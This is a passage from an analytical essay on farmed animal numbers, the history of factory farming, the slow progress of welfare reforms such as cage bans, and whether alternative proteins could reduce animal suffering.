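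Farmed shrimps and their relatives are even more numerous. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans* gives a range of 310 to 950 billion for 2022, including 230 to 780 billion shrimps and prawns. Land animals, fish and crustaceans together total between about 480 billion and 1.2 trillion farmed animals a year. Land animals, the only ones that governments count individually, are probably about a tenth of the total.

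### How many live on factory farms?

The most common estimates are that factory farms hold 99% of farmed animals in the United States and 74% of farmed land animals worldwide, or 94% of farmed animals worldwide if fish are included. All of these estimates come from the Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies how societies extend moral concern.

The American estimate is the better one. The country's farm census records how many animals each farm holds, and its environmental regulator defines a concentrated feeding operation partly by size. A medium-sized one has at least 300 cows or 37,500 chickens and confines them for at least 45 days a year. The institute counted the animals on farms above its thresholds. It estimated that these farms held more than 99% of meat chickens, more than 98% of pigs and laying hens, and 75% of cows in 2022, according to Our World in Data's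 *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023).

The thresholds are based on how many animals a farm has, not how much room they get. A barn with 500 cows counts the same whether it covers 500 square metres or 2,000. A steer that grazes for a year and then spends four months in a feedlot also counts as factory-farmed, although its life has little in common with a caged hen's. These problems hardly matter for chickens and pigs, because nearly all the large farms that raise them are crowded.

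The world estimate is much weaker. *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) says that its figure for land animals relies heavily on the Worldwatch Institute, whose method is unclear. The estimate was last updated in 2019, and farming has become more industrial since. The OECD's *Meat*, a 2026 market forecast, says pig production in Vietnam, Korea and the Philippines is moving from backyards to commercial farms, and Quillette reports that Chinese companies are building 26-storey pig farms.

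The estimate that 94% of farmed animals live on factory farms depends almost entirely on an assumption about fish. It includes about 31 billion land animals alive at any one time, 23 billion of them on factory farms, and 111 billion fish, all treated as factory-farmed. Together, that makes 134 billion factory-farmed animals out of 142 billion. But a carp in an earthen pond doesn't necessarily live like a salmon in a crowded cage. If only half the fish were counted as factory-farmed, the share would drop to 55%. It seems safe to say that most farmed land animals live on factory farms, and that in the United States almost all of them do, but the 94% figure shouldn't be relied on much.

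### How farmers made chicken cheap

In 1950 the average person in Britain ate less than an ounce (28 grams) of poultry a week, against eight ounces of beef. By the 1980s poultry had risen to seven ounces. *Agricultural production* (2023) links the change to the spread of broiler farms, which raise chickens bred for meat rather than eggs, and to prices that fell from the 1960s onwards.

The first change came from vitamin D, which chickens need sunlight to make. Chicks kept indoors through the winter used to develop rickets, which softens the bones, until farmers learned in the 1920s to prevent it by adding cod-liver oil to the feed. In 1923 Celia Steele of Ocean View, Delaware, ordered 50 chicks and received 500 by mistake. She raised them in a shed and sold the survivors for 62 cents a pound (more than ten dollars in today's money). Three years later she had room for 10,000. The vitamin lowered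 prices by making year-round production possible, and it spared the birds a painful disease, but it also removed the main reason to let them outside.

Large sheds then cut the cost of labour, since automatic feeders let one person look after tens of thousands of birds. Farmers could also control the heat and light, and a warm bird that hardly moves turns more of its feed into meat. The sheds protect the birds from foxes and frost, but the birds stand on their own droppings for weeks, and the ammonia burns their feet and irritates their eyes. British sheds typically hold 20,000 to 30,000 broilers or more, according to an RSPCA report quoted in MorningChores' *Chicken farming statistics*.

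Crowding on this scale would have killed many of the birds without drugs. From 1948 American farmers could put sulfaquinoxaline in the feed to control coccidiosis, a disease caused by a gut parasite that spreads through droppings. Around the same time, the biochemist Thomas Jukes and his colleagues at Lederle Laboratories found that chicks grew faster on the leftovers from making an antibiotic. The drugs protected birds from infection and farmers from losing whole flocks, which allowed farmers to crowd the birds more than before. Antibiotics probably increased growth less than people often suppose, at least in modern sheds. In 2007 Jay Graham and colleagues analysed a trial on seven million birds and found that the extra growth didn't cover the cost of the drugs.

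Breeding made the biggest difference. After the Second World War, the supermarket chain A&P sponsored a "Chicken of Tomorrow" contest to find a meatier bird, and specialist companies have selected for fast growth ever since. In 2003 Gerald Havenstein and colleagues measured the result by raising a 2001 commercial broiler alongside a strain not selected for growth since 1957. They tested each strain on both 1957 and 2001 feed to separate the effect of breeding from that of diet. The modern bird on modern feed weighed 1.8 kilograms after 32 days and had eaten about 1.5 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of body weight. The old strain on old feed would have needed 101 days to reach that weight, and 4.4 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of body weight. Breeding accounted for 85–90% of the difference in growth.

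Feed is the largest cost of raising a broiler, so chicken became far cheaper when the birds needed only a third as much of it. But many of the birds are now too heavy for their legs. In 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues reported that of 51,000 British broilers assessed at about 40 days old, more than a quarter walked badly and 3% could barely walk. The lameness apparently hurts. When T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered broilers a choice of feeds in 2000, lame birds ate more of the one containing a painkiller than healthy birds did, and the lamest ate the most. The chickens' parents have the same appetite and would become too fat to breed if they ate freely, so farmers keep them hungry.

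Feed also got cheaper. American maize yields rose from about 38 bushels an acre in 1950 to around 180 today, and soybean meal became an abundant source of protein. A complete diet ended most deficiency diseases, though rich feed also fuels the growth that makes the birds lame. A whole chicken now costs about two dollars a pound in American shops, less than a fifth of the price per pound that Steele got for live birds, adjusted for inflation.

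Harari, in a passage that Quillette quotes, observes that people could impose such extreme conditions only after scientists had learned "the secrets of birds, viruses, and antibiotics". This greater capability, in the form of knowledge and technology, relieved some kinds of suffering in chickens, caused others, and made it profitable to raise vastly more birds, without requiring anyone to dislike them.

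### From beef to chicken

A cow provides far more meat than a chicken, so the choice of meat has a large effect on how many animals die. The OECD's figures imply that the world produces about 76 million tonnes of beef a year and 148 million tonnes of poultry. Dividing by the number of animals slaughtered in 2024 gives:

- beef: 76 million tonnes ÷ 333 million cattle and buffalo = 228 kg per animal
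- poultry: 148 million tonnes ÷ 84.1 billion birds = 1.76 kg per bird
- birds needed to replace one cow: 228 ÷ 1.76 = about 130

Terrastendo puts the number at 138 for Australia and 182 for the United States, where cattle are especially heavy.

Someone who eats 9 kilograms of beef a year, roughly the world average, eats one cow every 25 years. Replacing that beef with chicken would mean eating five more birds a year, or about 130 over 25 years.

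Worldwide, however, people have mostly added chicken to their diets rather than given up beef. Annual beef consumption has stayed at about 9 kilograms per person since 1961, while poultry consumption has risen from under 3 kilograms to 17, according to Food Business MEA's *Chicken consumption rises as poultry becomes fastest-growing global meat*. The extra 14 kilograms come to about eight birds per person a year, almost the entire rise in animals killed per person in the first table.

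Counting deaths exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a broiler lives only about six weeks. If a beef animal lives for two years, swapping it for 130 chickens replaces two years of cattle life with fifteen years of chicken life. By that measure chicken is seven or eight times worse than beef, rather than 130 times. Chicken could still be better if a chicken suffers much less than a cow over the same time, but cattle usually spend a good part of their lives on pasture, and broilers hardly ever go outside.

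People often have respectable reasons for preferring chicken. *From pork to poultry* mentions health advice in rich countries to eat less red meat, and the modest amounts of feed and land that chickens need. Chicken also causes much less global warming per kilogram than beef, but Our World in Data warns that choosing meat with a lower carbon footprint often means killing more animals and treating them worse. Price matters too, and the FAO expected weaker buying power to push shoppers towards poultry in 2026, according to Agriland's *Why consumers might swap beef for poultry meat in 2026* (2026).

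### Forecasts for the 2030s

The OECD expects poultry consumption to grow by 20% and beef consumption by 8% by 2035. About a tenth of the extra poultry meat will come from heavier birds, so most of it will require more birds.

*Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* (McKay and Shah, 2025) covers aquatic animals and insects as well. McKay and Shah work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. They expect farmers to kill almost 6 trillion animals in 2033, 95% of them invertebrates, up from about 1.6 trillion animals in 2023. The third column below shows their figures, with 90% ranges where they give them.

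| Group | Recent yearly deaths | Forecast for 2033 | Evidence that they can suffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chickens | 78.5 billion (2024) | 11 billion more than in 2023 | Strong |
| Farmed fish | 86–180 billion (2022) | 19 billion more (12–26 billion) | Good, but some neuroscientists disagree |
| Farmed shrimps and prawns | 230–780 billion (2022) | 230 billion more (158–328 billion) | Limited, with few studies of the farmed species |
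| Black soldier flies and mealworms | very uncertain | 4.8 trillion in total (1.6–17.8 trillion) | Very limited, especially for larvae |

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), signed by hundreds of researchers, says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but only a realistic possibility of it in fish, crustaceans and insects. After the initial flinch, injured fish behave in ways that suggest they feel bad, but sceptics reply that fish lack the brain structures that produce pain in humans. Researchers have mostly studied adult insects, while farms mostly kill larvae. Insects still matter despite this uncertainty, because farms kill so many. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a larva feels anything should count 4.8 trillion deaths as an expected 48 billion deaths of feeling creatures, more than half the number of chickens killed,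 though each might feel very little.

The insect forecast may well be too high. It depends on whether companies can profit from selling larvae as animal feed, and one of the largest, Ÿnsect of France, went into liquidation in December 2025 after raising more than $600 million. Without insects, the forecast for 2033 is only about 1.1 trillion.

Some forecasters expect chicken numbers to fall later in the century. A reader's comment on McKay and Shah's forecast reproduces 2022 predictions from the website Metaculus: 82 billion chickens killed in 2032, 64 billion in 2052 and 9 billion in 2122. The forecasters expected the fall mainly because meat from plants or cell cultures would become cheap and good. They thought ethical concern would play only a minor role, at least until the middle of the century. If they are right, technology will reverse much of the increase it caused, even if people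 don't become kinder first.

### Would the animals be better off not existing?

Some people reply that farming benefits farm animals because they would otherwise never have lived. The English essayist Leslie Stephen joked in 1896 that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. They are right that very few broiler chickens would exist if everyone were vegetarian.

The reply works only if the animals' lives are worth living. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), written with Jayson Lusk, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood tried to score the lives of farm animals. He gave beef cattle and broilers positive scores, and caged hens and most pigs negative ones. If he is right about broilers, the growth in their numbers has added billions of lives that were good on balance. But the scores are one expert's impressions, and someone who gives more weight to lameness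 could easily put broilers below zero. For caged hens, whose scores were negative, the reply implies that creating more of them does more harm.

Giving a being a life worth living doesn't excuse whatever its creator then does to it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. The child may prefer being a slave to never having existed, but the couple still wrong it. Farmers likewise don't breed chickens for the chickens' sake, so the practice isn't kindness in the sense that matters here. The reply also doesn't help predict how a stronger party will treat weaker beings that already exist.

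### Were older farms any kinder?

Life on older farms could be dreadful for animals. The historian Keith Thomas, in *Man and the Natural World* (1983), describes early modern English farmers who fattened pigs in spaces too small to turn around in and kept poultry in the dark, sometimes after blinding them. Some people nailed geese to the floor by the webs of their feet, believing this would fatten them. In the Scottish Highlands, cattle went so hungry in winter that by spring people had to lift some to their feet.

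Modern broilers are also less likely to die before slaughter. According to the National Chicken Council, an American industry group, 18% of meat chickens did in 1925, and about 5% do now. Part of the reason is that chickens now live for 47 days instead of 112, but the death rate per week has still fallen by more than a third. An optimist can fairly count this as an improvement, but a chicken that survived in 1925 could usually walk properly and had probably been outdoors.

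So it isn't obvious that the average farm animal is worse off than its ancestors were, and the answer surely differs between species. It is much clearer that total harm has increased. Eleven times as many land animals die each year as in 1961, so the average harm to each one would have to fall by 91% to keep the total the same. Shorter lives account for some of the increase in deaths. The number of chickens alive at any one time has risen less, from about 4 billion to 27 billion, but the harm per bird at each moment would still have to fall by 85%. Fewer early deaths and less rickets don't come close to reducing harm that much, particularly in birds whose legs often can't carry them.

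## Why did cruelty to people fall while harm to animals grew?

Over four centuries Europeans became much less likely to kill one another, but the number of land animals that people kill for food has grown about elevenfold since 1961. Whatever protected people evidently protected animals much less.

An obvious difference is that people can fight back, strike, emigrate, trade, vote, sue and publish books about what someone did to them. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume considered a weaker party who could do none of this. He imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humans would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage" to them, but wouldn't owe them justice, and the creatures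 could own nothing that humans didn't let them keep. Hume thought this was "plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals".

The argument depends on Hume's view of justice. He held that rules about property and promises exist because they are useful to the people who keep them, and lapse when they stop being useful, as after a shipwreck or in a starving city. The stronger party gains nothing by following rules towards a being that can neither hurt nor help it. *Hume on Resentment* interprets the passage as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help to determine its conventions, and leaving everyone else to depend on compassion.

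Hume also described something like an expanding moral circle. He thought rules of justice begin in the family, spread to a society of several families, and then to other societies as people deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage". Peter Singer would extend the circle to animals, but on Hume's account justice extends only as far as mutual advantage, so it doesn't cover chickens.

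Even compassion may fail when one group has much more power than another. Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority over the "Indians" tempted them to see the relationship as like that between humans and animals, and that they then stopped being restrained by humanity as well as by justice.

### How much does resistance explain?

The end of slavery partly fits Hume's account. Enslaved people in Haiti revolted in 1791 and had won their independence by 1804. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 joined a rebellion at the end of 1831, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire less than two years later. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an autobiography in 1789 in which he described to British readers what the slave trade was like for its victims. Animals cannot organize a rebellion or publish accounts of how they are treated.

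But fear of revolt can't explain why people in Manchester signed petitions for abolition, since enslaved people posed no danger to them at home. The British also gave up a good deal for abolition. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years.

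Small children are a harder case for Hume, since they can't resist adults either. Unlike animals, they have relatives who speak for them, and every legislator was once a child. Yet Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, but none to protect children from cruel parents until 1889. So helplessness doesn't rule out legal protection. Hume's account is better at explaining why the protection of animals depends so heavily on how much the people who grant it have to give up.

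### Could Pinker's causes protect animals?

Steven Pinker credits five historical forces with reducing violence: the state, commerce, feminisation, cosmopolitanism and what he calls the escalator of reason.

A state that punishes attackers removes the profit from violence and the need to strike first or take revenge. Rulers have their own reason to stop feuds, because they lose tax revenue when their subjects kill each other. They have no such reason to protect hens. Legislators can still pass laws for animals, but they hear from farmers, while hens can't lobby for themselves. The main American animal-protection law, the Animal Welfare Act, exempts animals raised for food. The government also doesn't apply the federal humane-slaughter law to poultry, which make up nearly all the land animals slaughtered in the United States.

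Commerce makes other people more valuable alive than dead, because only living people can be customers, but it makes a broiler chicken more valuable dead, because its owner profits only from its meat. A laying hen is worth keeping alive while she lays well, usually for less than two years.

Feminisation, the growing influence of women's interests and values, looks like a more promising explanation. Frances Power Cobbe led the Victorian campaign against experiments on live animals, and women make up most of the animal movement today. But women in rich countries won the vote and much greater economic power in the same century that farmers built factory farms, so if their influence helped animals, other changes outweighed it.

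Pinker uses "cosmopolitanism" to mean the reading, travel and mass media that let people see life from someone else's position. It has occasionally helped animals. Anna Sewell's novel *Black Beauty* (1877), which a horse narrates, helped turn opinion against the bearing rein, a strap that forced carriage horses to hold their heads painfully high. But the growth of cities, which brought people into contact with strangers, also took farm animals out of their sight. Until 1855, Londoners could watch drovers beating cattle through the streets to Smithfield market. Activists now use hidden cameras to show the public what happens on farms. Several American states responded by making such filming a crime, though courts have struck down some of those laws.

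Reason is the only force on the list that requires nothing from the victim. Anyone who accepts that their own pain matters can ask why another being's pain shouldn't matter too, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham did for animals in 1789. Pinker counts animal rights among the "rights revolutions" of recent decades, and points out that animals couldn't have led that movement themselves.

Feminisation, cosmopolitanism and reason can therefore make people care more about animals. The state and commerce more likely caused the early fall in homicide, but they work mostly by changing what people gain or lose from how they treat one another, which does little for animals.

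### A simple model

The explanations so far concern either how much people care about a victim or what it costs them to be kind. A simple rule combines the two. Someone avoids a harm when

w × h > c

where w is the weight they give to the victim's interests compared with their own, h is the harm to the victim, and c is the cost of avoiding it, measured in the same units as the harm.

Suppose a mine owner can save £100 by leaving out a safety rail. The expected harm to the miners is equivalent to £2,000, but the owner gives their interests a weight of only 0.01, so he counts the harm as £20 and leaves the rail out. If the miners would respond with a strike that costs him £90, the net cost of installing the rail falls to £10. That is less than £20, so he installs it, although he still gives the miners' interests a weight of 0.01.

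Changes in c could explain much of the improvement in how people treat one another. Hens, however, never go on strike. Crowded poultry do harm people in some ways, such as by spreading bird flu, but governments usually respond by killing the flock or ordering farmers to keep outdoor birds inside.

New technology can also make kindness more expensive by making a cruel method profitable. Once cod-liver oil had made it safe to keep chicks indoors, letting them out meant giving up the savings from a large closed shed. Farmers could have been as compassionate as before and still treated their chickens worse.

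The rule is crude. It treats the decision as one person's, although a legislator often decides and somebody else bears the burden. It also treats w and c as independent, although wanting to eat an animal may lead people to persuade themselves that it doesn't matter. Still, the rule helps explain when campaigns for animals succeed.

### British blood sports, 1800 to 1835

In bull-baiting, spectators watched dogs attack a tethered bull. A bill to ban it failed in the House of Commons by two votes in 1800. William Windham, who opposed the bill, said it would be hypocritical for gentlemen who hunted to take away a poor man's amusement.

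In 1822 Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and MP, got Parliament to pass a law against cruelly beating or ill-treating horses, cattle and sheep, with fines of up to £5. Owners had little to lose from the law, since a drover who injured an ox usually damaged his employer's property. Courts decided the act didn't cover bulls, so baiting continued. In 1824 Martin helped found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which paid inspectors to bring prosecutions. In 1835 another act, promoted by the Quaker MP Joseph Pease, outlawed bull-baiting, bear-baiting, dogfighting and cockfighting.

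The campaigners included evangelicals, Quakers and magistrates who disliked rowdy crowds. Many pitied the animals, but they were mostly banning other people's entertainment. Even after the Reform Act of 1832, few labourers could vote. The clergyman Sydney Smith had mocked an earlier moral-reform society for suppressing only the vices of people with less than £500 a year. Parliament didn't ban hunting foxes with dogs in England and Wales until 2004.

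The spectators had plenty of substitutes, including boxing, horse racing and contests in which a terrier killed as many rats as it could. These contests flourished in London pubs for decades after 1835.

### Cages for laying hens

The campaign against cages is a better test, because egg farming is a large industry and almost everyone eats eggs. The European Union passed a law in 1999 that banned barren battery cages from 2012. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the law still allows "enriched" cages. These cages have perches and a nesting area and give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper.

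In 2018 Compassion in World Farming began a campaign to abolish the remaining cages for hens, pigs, calves, rabbits and other animals, and collected 1.4 million signatures. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, replied in 2021 that it intended to propose a ban by the end of 2023, according to its *End the Cage Age*. It made no proposal, and the organisers sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken its duty by failing to publish a new timetable.

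Campaigners celebrated the ruling, but the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that the court hasn't ordered a ban. The Commission has to give a timetable only while it still intends to act. The institute worries that the ruling could discourage the Commission from making such promises in future.

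In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would propose new rules for hens and broilers by the end of the year, and for pigs by mid-2027. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) notes that the plan omits ducks and rabbits. A leaked draft gives existing farms 12 years to remove their cages, so they could have until 2040, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). The Commission plans to present the proposal on 9 December. Britain's government has suggested January 2032 for its own cage ban. About 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU's flock, were still in enriched cages in 2025.

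The leaked estimates give rough numbers for the model. The reforms would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of an egg, including 0.1 cent for ending the killing of male chicks. The other 0.2 cents or so is mostly for getting rid of cages. A hen lays around 300 eggs a year, so freeing her from a cage costs about 60 cents a year. If the Commission averaged the cost over all eggs, including those from farms that have already converted, the cost for each caged hen would be nearly three times as high, or about €1.70. Even at the higher cost, someone who thinks a year outside a cage is worth €100 to a hen should favour the change if they give her interests only 2% of the weight they give their own.

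Reform has taken so long because, although it adds only about half a per cent to the price of eggs for shoppers, a farmer with cages has to pay for a new building or a major conversion. Such farmers are few, well organised and strongly motivated to resist it. Over time, though, farmers who have made the change come to support reform. The Brussels Times' *End of Cage Age* (2026) describes cage-free farmers joining a protest in Brussels to demand a ban on cages. They have already paid for the change, and a ban would make their competitors pay too.

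The United States has no national ban, so campaigners turned to state ballots. In 2016, 78% of voters in Massachusetts supported minimum space rules for hens, pigs and calves, and in 2018, 63% of Californians voted for Proposition 12. Both laws also apply to products from other states. To sell in California, a pork producer must give each breeding sow at least 24 square feet, while a typical crate measures two feet by seven, according to the Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026). Massachusetts had hardly any caged hens, so most of the farmers who had to change their methods couldn't vote on the law.

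The industry has fought Proposition 12 ever since. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that the federal government sued California in July 2025 over its egg rules, blaming them for high prices, while the law's supporters blamed bird flu. According to the National Law Review's *District Court Rules that DOJ Has No Standing* (2026), a judge dismissed that case in March 2026 because the government lacked standing, without deciding whether the rules were lawful. Neeley's *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling* (2026) reported that in July a court let a separate suit by the pork company Triumph Foods proceed but threw out most of its claims.

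Pork producers also wanted Congress to override such laws, arguing that farmers would otherwise face a patchwork of state regulations (Martin, 2026, *Proposition 12 Fight Puts U.S. Hog Production Rules Back in the Spotlight*). On 6 December, the Humane World Action Fund, a campaign group, announced, citing media reports, that negotiators had left the measure, the Save Our Bacon Act, out of the Farm Bill (*Major victory for farmed animals*, 2026). The fund counts this as the fifth such defeat since 2008. It lists more than 5,300 farmers and producers among the act's opponents, some of whom have presumably converted their barns and want to protect that investment.

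The recent fall in egg prices supports the view that bird flu, not cage-free rules, caused the earlier spike. Agri-Pulse (2026) reports that the average retail price fell from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen within a year as outbreaks declined, while the number of cage-free hens rose 16% to 146 million. If the rules had caused the spike, prices shouldn't have fallen so sharply while more farms were converting. The rules probably still make eggs somewhat more expensive in California.

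Companies have also promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually after campaigners threatened their reputations. Hens can't strike, and this pressure is the closest substitute they have. Of 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, 92% had kept their promises by August 2025, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. That figure makes the record look better than it is, because a small bakery counts as much as a supermarket chain and later deadlines are excluded. The American grocer Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. The report with the 92% figure praised Unilever, which The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* now lists among six global brands abandoning their promises.

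Progress also varies by country. About 48% of American laying hens were cage-free in May 2026, up from 42% in February 2025 (Iowa Egg Council, *Egg Industry Statistics*). Most companies that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 haven't delivered (Mukha, 2026, *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China*). In Japan, cage-free eggs make up only 1.12% of the market (Uehara-Cavalier, 2026, *Cage-Free Egg Market Prevalence In Japan And Future Strategy*).

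Our World in Data cites research suggesting that moving hens from battery cages to cage-free housing substantially reduces the time they spend in pain. But most cage-free hens still live in crowded barns, and campaigners have asked consumers to give up very little, since a cage-free egg is almost identical to a caged one.

### Commercial whaling

Optimists often cite whales, because a new technology seemed to save them. In the early nineteenth century people burned whale oil in lamps. Kerosene, a petroleum product that became widely available in the 1850s and 1860s, was cheaper, and the American whaling fleet shrank.

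But whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. Steam-powered boats and explosive harpoons let them catch fast species, such as the blue whale, that had escaped before. Chemists learned to harden whale oil into a fat suitable for margarine and soap, which created a new market just as the old one was disappearing. Factory ships then let crews process whales at sea off Antarctica. Whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales during the century, and catches peaked in the early 1960s.

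Governments set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to keep the industry supplied with whales, but it did this poorly. The Soviet Union secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than it reported because its fleets had production targets to meet, even though it had little use for many of the carcasses. By the 1970s, several species had nearly disappeared, vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine, and most whaling countries had stopped whaling.

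The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, starting with the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Greenpeace and other groups had campaigned for the moratorium, and Roger Payne's 1970 album of humpback whale songs had helped them by letting millions of people hear the animals. Countries without whalers, which had almost nothing to lose, had joined the commission and voted in favour. The United States could threaten to cut the fishing quotas of countries that refused to comply.

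Compassion mattered here, since governments could instead have set quotas that let whale stocks recover for later hunting. But it had its effect only after whales had become scarce and substitutes cheap. Norway and Japan still hunt whales commercially, though commercial catches have fallen from tens of thousands a year to roughly one thousand.

### Votes that failed

Voters have rejected animal welfare measures that would have cost them more. In September 2022, Switzerland voted on whether to abolish intensive livestock farming by 2050. The proposal would have held all farms and imported food to roughly the standards for organic farming. Nearly 63% voted no, and only the canton of Basel-City voted yes. Swiss rules were already strict, and opponents warned of much higher prices.

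In November 2024, about 64% of voters in Denver rejected a ban on slaughterhouses within the city. The ban would have closed one plant, a lamb slaughterhouse with about 160 workers, who owned part of the company. On the same day, Sonoma County in California rejected a ban on large factory farms by about 85% to 15%. Californians had passed Proposition 12 six years earlier, and people in Sonoma are unlikely to have stopped caring about hens since.

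The measures that passed and those that failed differed in their cost and in how visible that cost was. Proposition 12 raised egg and pork prices slightly for everybody, and most of the pig farmers it affected lived far away. Sonoma voters could drive past the farms that might close. The failed measures would also have prevented more harm per animal, so the model doesn't imply that they had to lose, but the cost appears to have increased faster than the benefit voters saw.

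### What people tell pollsters and what they buy

In polls, large majorities condemn ordinary farming methods. Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026) gathers surveys from many countries. In one survey of about 1,000 British adults, 96% said it was unacceptable to keep pigs for weeks in cages where they can't turn around, and no more than 13% accepted any one of the practices listed. In another, 56% of Britons and 45% of Americans supported banning factory farming. Yet about 90% of British adults eat meat or fish, and the number of animals slaughtered in Britain has risen by around 20% in a decade as people switched from red meat to poultry.

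The gap may be larger than it looks, because people also understate how much meat they eat. Faunalytics' *The Aspirational Plate* reports that more people call themselves vegetarian or vegan in polls than qualify when researchers ask exactly what they ate.

In a 2018 Quartz article, the research director of the Sentience Institute gave an optimistic reading of the gap. He argued that attitudes predict the future better than present behaviour does, and cited the institute's finding that 47% of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses. In his view, people buy factory-farmed meat because marketing misleads them, because they want to believe that the animals lived well, and because changing alone is harder than changing together. A lone vegan has to search every menu for a suitable dish, which would be unnecessary if everyone were vegan.

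He is right that acting together reduces the sacrifice each person has to make, and the cage votes support this, since many people who buy the cheapest eggs will vote to ban them. But people can express concern in a poll without giving anything up, and the same is nearly true of voting, because a single vote hardly ever decides the result. Denver's ballot is a useful check on the 47%, since only about 36% supported a real, local ban there, even though the city is fairly liberal.

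People can also hold conflicting attitudes. In a Sentience Institute survey of Americans, 69.6% felt some discomfort about how the food industry uses animals, but 97.5% called eating meat a personal choice and said nobody had the right to tell them what to do.

Eating meat may reduce people's concern for animals. In 2010 the psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave students either dried beef or cashew nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten the beef expressed moral concern for fewer kinds of animals and rated a cow's moral status lower. The study was small, but if the effect is real, w tends to fall when c is high.

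Lewis Bollard, who directed grants for farm animal welfare at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that factory farms stay open because people give animals little weight, not because money is short. The world already has enough wealth to end these farms "many times over", he writes, but people choose not to. In his view, most people think the cost is too high to pay for a chicken's sake.

### Kinder treatment, more harm

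The model also shows how people can become kinder while doing more harm. Suppose a country farms 1,000 animals, each of which suffers 10 units of harm a year. A reform would halve each animal's harm, at a cost equivalent to 0.8 units. If people give an animal's interests a weight of 0.1, the reform is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to them, so they reject it. A generation later the weight has doubled to 0.2, which makes the reform worth 1.0, so they adopt it.

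Over the same generation, better breeding and cheaper feed cut the price of meat, and the number of animals rises tenfold.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight given to an animal's interests | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Harm to each animal | 10 | 5 |
| Number of animals | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total harm | 10,000 | 50,000 |

In a made-up example, people come to care twice as much about animals and each animal suffers half as much, but there are ten times as many animals, so total harm is five times greater. This can happen without hypocrisy because reforms and growth in animal numbers come from different decisions. Voters compare the cost of larger cages with the benefit to hens, while the number of hens depends on how many eggs people buy at the going price. Few shoppers think of themselves as deciding how many hens will exist.

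The same problem hardly arises with violence between people. Nobody breeds people in order to assault them, so when the risk to each person halves, the total usually falls too unless the population doubles.

### Could technology make kindness cheap?

The best case for optimism is that capability will eventually lower c until even a small amount of concern is enough. This happened with horses and mules. The United States had about 25 million of them around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, because cars, trucks and tractors did their work better. Engines ended much of the whipping and overwork that a century of cruelty laws had only reduced, although the inventors of those engines weren't trying to help horses.

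Quartz's article makes a similar prediction about meat. Animals return only about one calorie for every ten they eat, because they also use food to grow bones, walk around and run a brain. A factory that turned plants or cells directly into meat could avoid much of that waste. Bollard similarly argues that farmers can make animals only so much more efficient, whereas companies that start from cells or plants have more freedom, and that AI could help them find better products.

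He is less hopeful about improving the farms themselves. The meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which save money, but mostly avoided technologies that mainly benefit the animals. One of his examples is in-ovo sexing, which identifies male embryos so that hatcheries needn't kill the chicks. Some European hatcheries now use it, after Germany and France banned the routine killing of male chicks. The technology made these bans affordable, but the industry would not have adopted it widely without them. The leaked EU draft would extend such a ban across the bloc.

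Plant-based milk accounts for around a seventh of American retail spending on milk, but plant-based meat accounts for only about 1% of retail meat sales, and its sales have fallen since the early 2020s. It usually costs more than animal meat, and many people who try it don't buy it again. When the supermarket Lidl cut its plant-based products in Germany to the price of their animal equivalents in 2023, it reported that their sales rose by more than 30%, but an increase of that size would still leave plant-based meat with a tiny share of the market. Jacob Peacock of Rethink Priorities argued in the same year that even plant-based meat that matched ordinary meat on price, taste and convenience wouldn't currently replace most of it, since people also choose food out of habit and identity.

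Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, avoids the objection that it isn't meat. Singapore approved its sale in 2020 and the United States in 2023, and British shops began selling pet food containing it in 2025. Producers still make very little of it, at high cost. Investment fell from over a billion dollars in 2021 to about $140 million in 2024. One American producer, Believer Meats, built a large factory in North Carolina, received approval to sell its chicken in late 2025 and shut down within weeks. In April 2026, Our World in Data still described the challenge ahead as making alternative proteins cheaper, tastier and easier to buy.

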